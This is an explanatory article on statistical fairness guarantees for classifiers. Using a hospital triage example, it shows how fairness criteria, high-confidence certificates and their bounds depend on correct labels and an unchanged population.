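# Fairness guarantees for classifiers when labels are wrong or the population changes

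## What does it mean to guarantee that a classifier is fair?

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into classes, usually one that a computer has fitted to past data. Banks use classifiers to identify loan applicants who are likely to repay, and hospitals use them to identify patients who need more care. A fairness guarantee is a statement, backed by a proof, that a classifier's decisions treat groups of people alike by some statistical measure, to within a stated tolerance and with a stated confidence. The proof usually requires that the data record each person's outcome correctly and that the people the classifier is later used on resemble the people in the data.

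Hospitals are a convenient example because so many already use predictive models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a survey of US acute care hospitals that 71% used predictive models tied to their electronic health records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 87% had models that identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. 74% said they had evaluated at least a few of their models for bias, and 57% said they had evaluated all or most of them.

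### A hospital that flags patients for extra care

Suppose a hospital can offer extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse, to some patients, and wants to choose those who are seriously ill. It knows each patient's age, past admissions, test results and prescriptions, which are called features. A learning program uses past patients' records to fit a score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for people who are seriously ill. The hospital then chooses a decision threshold, say 0.5, and flags everyone whose score reaches it. A lower threshold flags more people who are seriously ill, but also more who are not. The score and the threshold together make up the classifier, and a flag is its positive decision.

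What the hospital cares about is whether a patient is ill. That is the true label. Its files contain a recorded label, an entry showing whether a doctor diagnosed the illness. The two can differ, but for the moment let them agree. Let every patient also belong to one of two groups, A and B, which might be two sexes or two ethnic groups, and let the classifier produce the same counts in each:

| Per 1,000 patients, in either group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
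|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Not ill | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, here 400 in 1,000, or 0.4. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags, 320 of 400, or 0.8. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients who are not ill but whom it flags anyway, 120 of 600, or 0.2. The acceptance rate is the share of the whole group that gets a flag, 0.44; the name comes from settings such as lending, where a positive decision is an acceptance. As Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, point out, the base rate and the two error-related rates fix the acceptance rate:

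acceptance rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

### Four criteria

Here $G$ is a patient's group, $Y = 1$ means the patient is ill, and $\hat{Y} = 1$ means the classifier flags the patient. Each common fairness criterion requires one or two conditional probabilities to be equal across groups.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

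Demographic parity suits hiring or admissions, where law or regulation may call for selecting equal proportions of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. First, a hospital could satisfy the criterion by flagging the sickest 44% of patients in group A and a random 44% of group B. Second, if illness is more common in one group, a perfect classifier, which flags exactly the patients who are ill, would violate it.

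Hardt and his co-authors proposed two criteria that a perfect classifier always meets. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that an ill patient has the same chance of a flag in either group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

Equalized odds adds the same demand for patients who are not ill, and so requires equal false positive rates as well:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

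Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the patients with a flag and requires that an equal share of them be ill in each group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B).$$

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. If the PPV is the same in every group, a doctor can read a flag the same way whichever group the patient belongs to.

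The example hospital meets all four. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 0.44, a true positive rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a positive predictive value of 320/440, about 0.73. An auditor needs only each patient's group, label and decision to check this. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious because they do not depend on the features or the classifier's internal form. They also do not depend on how one patient's treatment compares with another's. Individual fairness, a separate family of criteria, requires similar people to receive similar decisions, but someone must first define how to measure similarity. Researchers more often work with the group criteria because they are easier to measure.

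All four hold together in this hospital because illness is equally common in both groups. They cannot all hold when the base rates differ. In that case, groups with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates have equal acceptance rates only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The flag then gives no information about illness, so the share of ill patients among those flagged equals each group's base rate and therefore differs between the groups.

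Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a sharper conflict, between predictive parity and equalized odds alone. With $p$ for the base rate, her identity is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

If PPV and TPR match across groups while $p$ does not, FPR has to differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct. In the Broward County, Florida, data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and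 39% for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

The conflict arises even without a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three properties of the scores themselves: a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of illness in each group, ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and so do patients who are not ill. They proved that a score can have all three only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Anyone who wants a guarantee must therefore first decide which criterion it should cover.

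### In the sample, in the population, after deployment

Exact equality is unrealistic with real data, so a guarantee concerns the fairness gap, which is the difference between groups in the rate that the criterion requires to be equal. For equal opportunity, the gap is |TPR in group A − TPR in group B|, and the hospital might tolerate a gap of up to 0.05. The statement "the gap is below 0.05" can mean three different things.

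A fairness guarantee can be a claim about a sample. For example, an auditor might pull the files of 100 ill patients from each group and find that the classifier flagged 80 in group A and 78 in group B. The gap in flagging rates among these 200 people is 0.02, which the auditor can calculate from the counts without a theorem.

It can be a claim about the training population, meaning all the people from whom the hospital drew its data. Here chance comes in. If the true positive rate were exactly 0.8 in both groups, two samples of 100 would still differ by five percentage points or more about two times in five, and a real gap can just as easily vanish in a lucky sample. Much of the early theory leaves this problem aside: Hardt and his co-authors ignore sampling error and assume that the joint distribution of group, label and decision is known. A high-confidence guarantee does not. Giguere,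 Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, define it as a property of the procedure that turns data into a classifier. In slightly simplified notation, with $D$ for the data, $\theta_D$ for the classifier that the procedure returns, $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance and $\delta$ for the permitted chance of error, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(\text{gap}(\theta_D) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

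The probability is over the random draw of the data. With $\delta = 0.05$, if many hospitals each drew their own data and followed the procedure, no more than about one in twenty would get a classifier whose gap in the training population exceeds the tolerance. The guarantee does not mean that the classifier treats 95% of patients fairly. The procedure may also return "no solution found" when the data cannot support a fair classifier, and the definition counts that result as fair. A procedure that always returned it would meet the definition without ever producing a classifier, so a useful method must also return a classifier reasonably often.

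Finally, the guarantee can be a claim about the deployment population, the people on whom the hospital will use the classifier. This is the claim that patients and regulators care about, and it does not follow from the claim about the training population. Giguere and colleagues state formally that a procedure can satisfy the inequality above for the training population and fail it for the deployment population, however small $\delta$ is. More data from the training population will not help, because sampling error does not cause the failure. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) write the gap as a function of both the classifier and the population. Under this definition, a classifier can only be fair to within $\varepsilon$ on a particular population.

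Two assumptions carry the hospital from its files to the claim it wants:

- Recorded labels are true labels. Otherwise the auditor has measured how the classifier treats people with a diagnosis, and the statistics extend that measurement, accurately, to the wrong quantity.
- The deployment population is the training population, in the sense that features, labels and groups occur together with the same frequencies in both.

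Two assumptions are routine in the literature. Criteria that use the label, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds, assume that labels are free from bias, and most methods for making classifiers fair assume that the population stays the same after deployment (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*).

### Ways for the labels to be wrong

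Label noise is any difference between recorded and true labels. A group's noise rate is the probability that a positive true label is recorded as negative, or a negative one as positive. If doctors miss the illness in 100 of the 400 ill patients in group B, the noise rate among them is 0.25, and the group's base rate appears to be 0.3 instead of 0.4. Label bias occurs when the errors are systematically worse for one group, as they would be here if doctors missed no ill patients in group A. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term more broadly, for any systematic error in measuring the outcome, and contrast it with random noise.

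Label errors often arise when an institution cannot observe the outcome it cares about and records a proxy instead. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem in her own analysis, which uses data on rearrest to study reoffending. US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a fairness test on these data can be misleading.

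The hospital example also has a real counterpart. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Unequal access to care reduced spending on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

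### Ways for the population to change

Types of population change are named according to what changes and what stays the same. In the formulas below, $X$ stands for the features.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, $P(X \mid G)$ | The chance of a positive label given the features, $P(Y \mid X, G)$ | Patients are older, but someone with a given file is as likely to be ill as before |
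| Base-rate shift | The base rate within groups, $P(Y \mid G)$ | The features of positives and of negatives in each group, $P(X \mid Y, G)$ | An illness spreads in group B, and ill patients have the same kinds of files as earlier ones |
| Demographic shift | The proportions of the groups, $P(G)$ | Everything within each group, $P(X, Y \mid G)$ | A nearby clinic closes and more patients from group B arrive |
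| Concept shift | The relation between features and labels, $P(Y \mid X, G)$ | Possibly the mix of features | A new drug makes patients with a given file less likely to be ill |

Papers differ in the names and definitions they use for these shifts. Base-rate shift is often called label shift or prior probability shift. The classical assumption is that the mix of features stays fixed among all positives taken together, without separating them by group. Asiaee and Aryan apply this condition within each group, so the base rate can rise in one group and stay level in the other. Their motivating example is a hospital that trains a model on 2019 data and finds by 2023 that a disease has become much more common in one demographic group. Definitions of covariate shift also differ. In the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), the mix of features only has to change,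 while Chen and colleagues also require the chance of a positive label given the features to stay fixed. A proof that uses the stricter definition does not cover every case allowed by the looser one.

In demographic shift, the groups whose proportions change can differ from the groups the fairness criterion compares. A university might want to treat men and women equally while the racial mix of its applicants changes. The rates for men and for women can then change because each is an average over a different mix of people.

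The kinds of shift also overlap. When a base rate rises, a patient with a given set of test results usually becomes more likely to be ill, so a base-rate shift changes $P(Y \mid X, G)$ too. It is still distinct because the distribution of features among the ill, and among the well, stays the same. A hospital that moves its classifier to a new town may encounter an older population, a different ethnic mix and more of the disease at the same time, and Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most shifts in real settings combine several kinds in this way.

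## How is a fairness guarantee produced, and where do the two assumptions enter?

Barrainkua and colleagues divide methods for making a classifier fair into pre-processing, which changes the data before training, in-processing, which changes the training itself, and post-processing, which changes the decisions of a finished classifier. Another approach adds a final statistical test and withholds any classifier that fails. The hospital that flags patients for extra care could use any of these, and adjusting its thresholds is the simplest.

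### Adjusting the thresholds

Suppose the hospital's score, with a threshold of 0.5, catches 80% of ill patients in group A and 70% in group B. The hospital can lower the threshold for group B alone until that group's true positive rate also reaches 80%. Hardt and colleagues show that two fixed thresholds, one per group, are enough for equal opportunity, provided the rates change continuously with the threshold. Many pairs of thresholds equalize the true positive rates, so the hospital assigns a loss to each missed patient and each needless flag, and searches for the shared rate with the lowest expected loss.

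Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates have to match too. As a group's threshold falls, both of its rates rise, tracing its ROC curve. The two groups must end up at the same point, but their curves may not cross at a useful one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising. Suppose that in group B a false positive rate of 0.2 comes with a true positive rate of 0.7. In group A, a strict threshold gives a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and a lenient one gives 0.9 and 0.35. The hospital flags everyone in group A above the strict threshold and nobody below the lenient one, and tosses a fair coin for each person in between. Group A then has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the same as group B.

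A single threshold would have caught 80% of the ill patients in group A at the same false positive rate, so the hospital achieves equality by serving group A less well. In general, the group for which the score is least accurate limits what the hospital can achieve for everyone. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on that group.

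The result is exact only if the hospital knows the true rates in each group, but it has to estimate them from its files. The method also requires the hospital to know each patient's group when it makes the decision.

### Training under a constraint

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds the fairness criterion into training, so people's groups need to be recorded only in the training data. Its method, called a reduction, turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes carry more weight than others. Any learning program that accepts such weights can solve these problems.

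The first step is to write the fairness criterion as limits on averages. For demographic parity, the acceptance rate in each group may differ from the overall acceptance rate by at most a chosen amount. Equal opportunity and equalized odds have the same form but average over people who share a label. Predictive parity does not fit this form because it averages over the people the classifier accepts, and that set changes with the classifier.

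The second step puts a price on breaking each limit. Let $\lambda_g$ be the price for group $g$, positive if the classifier flags the group too often and negative if it flags the group too seldom, and let $p_g$ be the group's share of the data. For demographic parity, not flagging a patient costs 1 if the patient's label is positive and 0 otherwise. Flagging a patient in group $g$ costs

$$\mathbf{1}[Y=0] + \frac{\lambda_g}{p_g} - \sum_{g'} \lambda_{g'}.$$

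Suppose the groups are equally large and the current classifier flags group A too often, so that $\lambda_A = 0.1$ and $\lambda_B = -0.1$. The penalty for flagging then rises by 0.2 in group A and falls by 0.2 in group B. The net penalty for missing an ill patient becomes 0.8 in group A and 1.2 in group B, and the net penalty for flagging a patient who is not ill becomes 1.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B. As a result, the learning program flags more people in group B. If the adjustment grows beyond 1, flagging has a lower penalty than not flagging for every patient in group B, including those who are not ill, and the program in effect trains on changed labels.

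In the third step, the algorithm raises the penalties on whichever limits the latest classifier breaks and trains again. It repeats this until neither new penalties nor a new classifier would change the result by more than a set amount. It returns every classifier it trained, and the computer picks one at random for each decision.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting classifier meets the limits in the population to within an error that shrinks as the data grow. For most families of classifiers, the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For demographic parity, $n$ is the number of people in the group. For equalized odds, it is the number of people in the group who have the same label, so a hospital with 100,000 files but only 200 ill patients in group B has $n = 200$ for that group's true positive rate. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so the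 hospital cannot use it to calculate a numerical bound on the error for its own classifier.

Open-source toolkits such as AIF360 include the method. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on such tools, warns that in AIF360's version the difference between two groups can be twice the limit the user sets. This can happen because the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, and one group can be above that rate and the other below it.

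### Testing before release

A hospital can measure the gap on its own files, but the result can mislead if it used the same files to choose the classifier. If it trains many classifiers and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, that gap may be small only by chance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) show in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* that if each unfair candidate has a chance $\delta$ of looking fair, the chance of ending up with an unfair classifier can be as high as $\delta$ times the number of candidates. With $\delta = 0.05$ and twenty candidates, that product is 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

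Their remedy is a class of algorithms that they call Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A typical one has three stages:

1. It splits the data into two parts, for example 20% for choosing a classifier and 80% for testing it.
2. Using only the first part, it looks for an accurate classifier that is likely to pass the test. It usually predicts the test result with extra caution, because it consults the same data again and again.
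3. Using only the second part, it computes an upper bound on the fairness gap. If the bound is within the tolerance, it returns the classifier. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the third stage. A poor search in the second stage leads to more refusals, but it does not make an unfair classifier more likely to be accepted. A refusal is harmless when the institution can carry on as before. Thomas and colleagues accept that the approach may not suit cases that require a new decision rule.

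They tested the method on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting from entrance exam scores whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0. They imposed five fairness criteria, one at a time, with $\delta = 0.05$, and ran 250 trials. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. Fairlearn, which implements the reductions method, and another method, Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one criterion. Different requirements explain part of this result. Agarwal and colleagues allow the gap to exceed the user's limit by the sampling error, while a Seldonian test requires the gap plus the sampling error to stay within the limit.

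Giguere and colleagues later adapted the scheme to populations that change, in an algorithm called Shifty.

### One bound in full

Suppose the hospital's test data contains 1,000 patients with a positive recorded label in each group. The classifier flags 800 of them in group A and 780 in group B, so the observed gap in rates is 0.02. The hospital wants a statement about equal opportunity that holds with 95% confidence. Let $\tilde{Y}$ be the recorded label and $Y$ the true one.

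1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its expected value by chance. Let $\hat{r}_g$ be the observed flagging rate in group $g$, $r_g$ the rate among all recorded positives of that group in the training population, and $n$ the number of files. If the files are independent draws from the training population, then
$$\Pr\big(|\hat{r}_g - r_g| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

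2. There are two groups and a total allowance of 0.05 for error, so each group gets 0.025. Setting $2e^{-2nt^2} = 0.025$ gives
$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{4.382}{2000}} \approx 0.047.$$

3. In the worst case the two errors point in opposite directions. With 95% confidence, therefore,
$$|r_A - r_B| \le 0.02 + 2 \times 0.0468 \approx 0.114.$$

4. The hospital replaces recorded labels by true ones:
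$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{train}}(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \tilde{Y}=1, G=g) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{train}}(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g).$$
This line uses the assumption that the labels are correct.

5. The hospital replaces the training population by the deployment population:
$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{train}}(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{deploy}}(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g).$$
This line uses the assumption of identical distribution.

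Published proofs rarely write out the last two lines. Their notation has only one symbol for the label and one for the population, which makes both replacements automatic. Hardt and colleagues define $Y$ as the true outcome. Agarwal and colleagues state their guarantee for the "true but unknown distribution" of features, groups and labels, and draw their training examples from it. Thomas and colleagues state the assumption for their general algorithm in a single phrase, which requires the training data and the data used to judge the result to be independent and identically distributed. In their running example, about job applicants, they equate an applicant's actual aptitude with the performance the employer observed.

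The number of files $n$ appears only in the first three lines. With the observed gap held at 0.02, the bound behaves as follows:

| Recorded positives per group | Margin per group | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.029 |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution. Thomas and colleagues also offer versions that use Student's t-test, which assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed. With 1,000 patients per group, the t-test would certify a gap of about 0.056, instead of 0.114 with Hoeffding's inequality. They call these versions quasi-Seldonian because the assumption is reasonable but not strictly true.

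If the assumptions in lines 4 and 5 fail, each failure adds an error of its own:

deployment gap ≤ observed gap + sampling margin + label error + population error.

The label error is the difference between the gap measured with recorded labels and the gap measured with true labels, both in the training population. The population error is the difference between the true gaps in the training and deployment populations. Neither error depends on the sample size $n$, so a hospital that collects ten times as many files from the same town, with the same diagnostic habits, changes neither.

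More data can make a certificate false when the population changes. Suppose the classifier moves to a town where its real gap is 0.10. The certificate from 1,000 patients per group, "below 0.114", is still true there because its wide margin happens to cover the change, but the certificate from 10,000 patients, "below 0.05", is false.

### Bounding every classifier at once

The methods described so far each certify one classifier. Sometimes one organisation prepares the data and others train classifiers on them, for purposes the first does not control. For this case, *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) certifies an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every classifier that anyone could train on the prepared data, including one built to discriminate.

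They do this by throwing information away. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells by their features, and everyone in a cell gets the same new description. A classifier that sees only the description cannot tell the people in a cell apart. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, and 40%, 30% and 30% of group B. A classifier that flags only the first cell has a gap of 0.10, and no other choice of cells gives a larger one. In general the largest possible gap is

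$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big|\Pr(\text{cell } i \mid A) - \Pr(\text{cell } i \mid B)\big|.$$

The organisation has to estimate these shares from a sample, so FARE adds margins in three stages. It bounds each group's share of the whole population, then each group's share of every cell, and finally the average over the cells. The FARE paper sets the allowed error probabilities at 0.005, 0.04 and 0.005, which add up to 0.05.

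In an experiment on health records, with patients over and under 60 as the groups, one classifier reached 79.3% accuracy with an observed gap of 26.2 percentage points and a certified limit of 39.1 points. Another 24 classifiers trained on the same descriptions, half of them to be as unfair as possible, all stayed below the limit. However, a limit that high still permits a lot of unfairness. Using fewer cells lowers the certified limit but makes the classifier less accurate. In one set of runs, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 80.5% and the certified gap from 6.7 to 19.1 points.

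FARE also shows that a guarantee can depend on one assumption without the other. Its certificate for demographic parity uses only cells and groups. The labels help to shape the tree, but the proof doesn't use them, so wrong labels cannot make this certificate false. The version for equal opportunity runs the same calculation on people with a positive label, so it does assume that the labels are correct. Both versions need the population to stay the same. Jovanović and colleagues call their certificate distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the population looks like, but the sample must still come from the population in which people will use the classifier.

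### What a random split can detect

Researchers usually test these methods by dividing a dataset at random, training on one part and measuring the fairness gap on the other. Agarwal and colleagues did so with four datasets, using 75% of each for training and 25% for testing:

| Dataset | People | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Gender; in a second run, gender and race |
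| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

Almost all the methods in the comparison greatly reduced the gap on the test data with little loss of accuracy. The threshold method of Hardt and colleagues left gaps that were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

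A classifier can meet a fairness criterion on its training data by fitting chance patterns in that data, and a test on held-out data will expose this. In the worked bound, such a test checks the first three lines.

Testing on a randomly held-out part of the data cannot check the assumption that the population stays the same, because the random split makes that assumption true for the two parts. Both come from one group of people, collected in the same place and period and divided at random, so any difference between them is sampling error. If the hospital's patients change next year, neither part will show it.

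Label errors go undetected for a similar reason. In the earlier example, doctors missed 100 of the 400 ill patients in group B. After a random split, about a quarter of the ill patients in group B lack a diagnosis in both the training part and the test part. An auditor who computes the true positive rate from the test labels leaves these patients out. If the classifier flags 240 of the 300 diagnosed patients and only 20 of the 100 undiagnosed ones, the auditor reports a rate of 0.8, while the real rate is 260 in 400, or 0.65. Worse, if the classifier has learned not to flag the kind of patients doctors miss, the test counts each undiagnosed ill patient it fails to flag as a correct decision. In the COMPAS data, the rearrest labels likewise contain the same errors in both parts.

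An auditor needs data from the new population to detect a change in the population, and a second, better measurement of the outcome to detect label errors. Jovanović and colleagues, for example, trained FARE on Californian income data from 2015, tested it on data from both 2015 and 2016, and found some degradation in the later year. Barrainkua and colleagues report that most evaluations still draw the training and test data from the same distribution.

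### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made certificates tighter and extended them to more kinds of classifier. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, remove the need to reserve data for a separate test. Their classifier is a weighted vote among many simple ones. They fix one set of weights before seeing the data, learn another from the data, and charge for the distance between the two, which they measure by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. An older bound of this type, which they restate in general form and then improve on, is

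$$\text{gap} \le \text{observed gap} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(4\sqrt{n_A}/\delta)}{2n_A}} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(4\sqrt{n_B}/\delta)}{2n_B}}.$$

For the hospital, with 1,000 ill patients per group and an observed gap of 0.02, this older bound is 0.145 if the weights have not moved and about 0.21 if KL is 10. Both values are looser than the 0.114 from Hoeffding's inequality, but the hospital can use every file for both training and the certificate. The older bound covers only a classifier that picks one member of the vote at random for each decision. Bastian and colleagues also cover the ordinary majority vote, and their training procedure directly minimises the bounds on error and unfairness, so it produces the certificate along with the classifier.

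The guarantee covers demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. It applies to one unknown distribution, from which the whole sample is drawn independently, and it takes the labels as given. The new mathematics replaces the first three lines of the hospital's proof and leaves the other two unchanged.

Other recent results also work on sampling error:

- *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) supplies a finite-sample guarantee for a post-processing method, the part that Hardt and colleagues left out. One of its conditions on sample size depends on the smallest group's share of the population. With two classes, two groups and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires about 115 records if the groups are equally large and about 1,150 if one of them makes up 5%.
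- *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) calculates how much data an auditor needs to estimate the demographic parity gap for any model in a finite collection. The number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance quadruples the sample, but only with the logarithm of the number of models. Demographic parity involves no labels, which leaves the auditor with the population assumption alone.
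- *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies the Seldonian scheme to prepared data of the kind that FARE produces. As in the earlier *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), the algorithm proposes a candidate and then tests it on held-out data. The newer test pits the candidate against a model trained to exploit it.

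*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) relaxes the population assumption itself, by certifying a range of distributions around the sample instead of a single one.

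## Which fairness criteria survive which change in the population?

The last term in the worked bound was the population error, which we can calculate exactly with algebra if the classifier is fixed and the shift is known. Suppose the recorded labels are correct and the hospital knows every rate in its training population, so a change in the population is the only possible source of error.

An acceptance rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate are all shares of flagged people. They differ in the set of people they cover: a whole group, its ill patients, or its patients who are not ill. The classifier decides from a patient's features, and sometimes the patient's group, so the share of flags in a set can change only if the mix of features in that set changes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, turn this into a condition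 for each criterion:

- Demographic parity carries over if each group as a whole has the same mix of features in both populations.
- Equal opportunity carries over if the ill patients in each group do.
- Equalized odds carries over if the ill patients in each group do, and so do the patients who are not ill.

Predictive parity needs separate treatment because it concerns the share of ill patients among those flagged.

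A hospital can check the condition for demographic parity as soon as it has files from the new population. Checking the conditions for equal opportunity and equalized odds also requires knowing which new patients are ill. Singh and colleagues point out that these two conditions can't be tested without those labels, so a hospital that lacks them has to rely on what it knows about how the population is changing.

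### When illness becomes more common in one group

A base-rate shift, by definition, leaves the mix of features among ill patients and among other patients unchanged within each group, so a classifier that satisfied equalized odds before the shift still satisfies it afterwards without adjustment. Asiaee and Aryan prove this in a few lines. A patient's score depends only on the patient's features and group. If the ill patients in group B have the same mix of features as before, they also have the same distribution of scores, and the same share of them reaches any given threshold. The same holds for patients who are not ill, so each group keeps its whole ROC curve.

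Suppose the base rate in group B of the example hospital rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while group A stays as it was:

| Group B, per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 400 | 600 |
| Ill and flagged | 320 | 480 |
| Not ill but flagged | 120 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 0.73 | 0.86 |

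Group A still has the values in the "Before" column. The equalized odds gap is still zero, but the demographic parity gap is now 0.12 and the predictive parity gap is now 0.13.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict once base rates differ, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also shows. Here demographic parity is the one that fails. This doesn't necessarily mean that the hospital now treats anyone worse, because even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20 in the new population, compared with the hospital's 0.12.

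The acceptance rate is linear in the base rate, with slope TPR − FPR. Here the slope is 0.6, so each rise of 10 percentage points in the base rate adds 6 points to the acceptance rate. A more informative classifier has a steeper slope, so the same change in base rate moves it further from demographic parity. If the hospital tolerates a gap of 0.05, group B's base rate can move by about 8 points relative to group A's before the gap exceeds that limit.

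The positive predictive value follows a curve:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's base rate. With the hospital's error rates, an increase in the base rate from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the PPV from 0.17 to 0.31. An increase from 0.80 to 0.85 raises it only from 0.94 to 0.96. Predictive parity is therefore most fragile for rare conditions.

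Asiaee and Aryan checked these formulas on simulated data, varying the base rates of two groups from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also used the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. They changed the base rates by resampling people within each combination of group and label, which keeps the features of positives and negatives fixed. A classifier with no correction for the shift had a demographic parity gap of 0.149 when the base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, and 0.216 when they were 0.08 and 0.45. Such experiments confirm the formulas but give no evidence on how often real populations change in this way.

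### Demographic parity at two sets of base rates

The hospital's loss of demographic parity is almost unavoidable. Asiaee and Aryan prove that if a classifier with fixed thresholds satisfies demographic parity at two different sets of base rates, one of two things must be true. Either its flags carry no information in any group, so that TPR = FPR, or the changes in the base rates satisfy

$$\frac{\pi'_A-\pi_A}{\pi'_B-\pi_B}=\frac{\text{TPR}_B-\text{FPR}_B}{\text{TPR}_A-\text{FPR}_A},$$

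where a prime marks the value after the shift.

The proof uses only the formula for the acceptance rate. Write $d_g = \text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g$ for the slope in group $g$, so that the group's acceptance rate is $\text{FPR}_g + \pi_g d_g$. Demographic parity before and after the shift gives two equations:

$$\text{FPR}_A + \pi_A d_A = \text{FPR}_B + \pi_B d_B,$$
$$\text{FPR}_A + \pi'_A d_A = \text{FPR}_B + \pi'_B d_B.$$

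Subtracting the first from the second removes the false positive rates:

$$(\pi'_A - \pi_A)\,d_A = (\pi'_B - \pi_B)\,d_B.$$

Both groups' acceptance rates must therefore move by the same amount. If both slopes are zero, neither rate moves. If neither slope is zero and both base rates change, dividing gives the theorem's condition. The subtracted equation also allows a case that the theorem omits, in which only group B's base rate changes and the flags carry no information in group B, though they may in group A.

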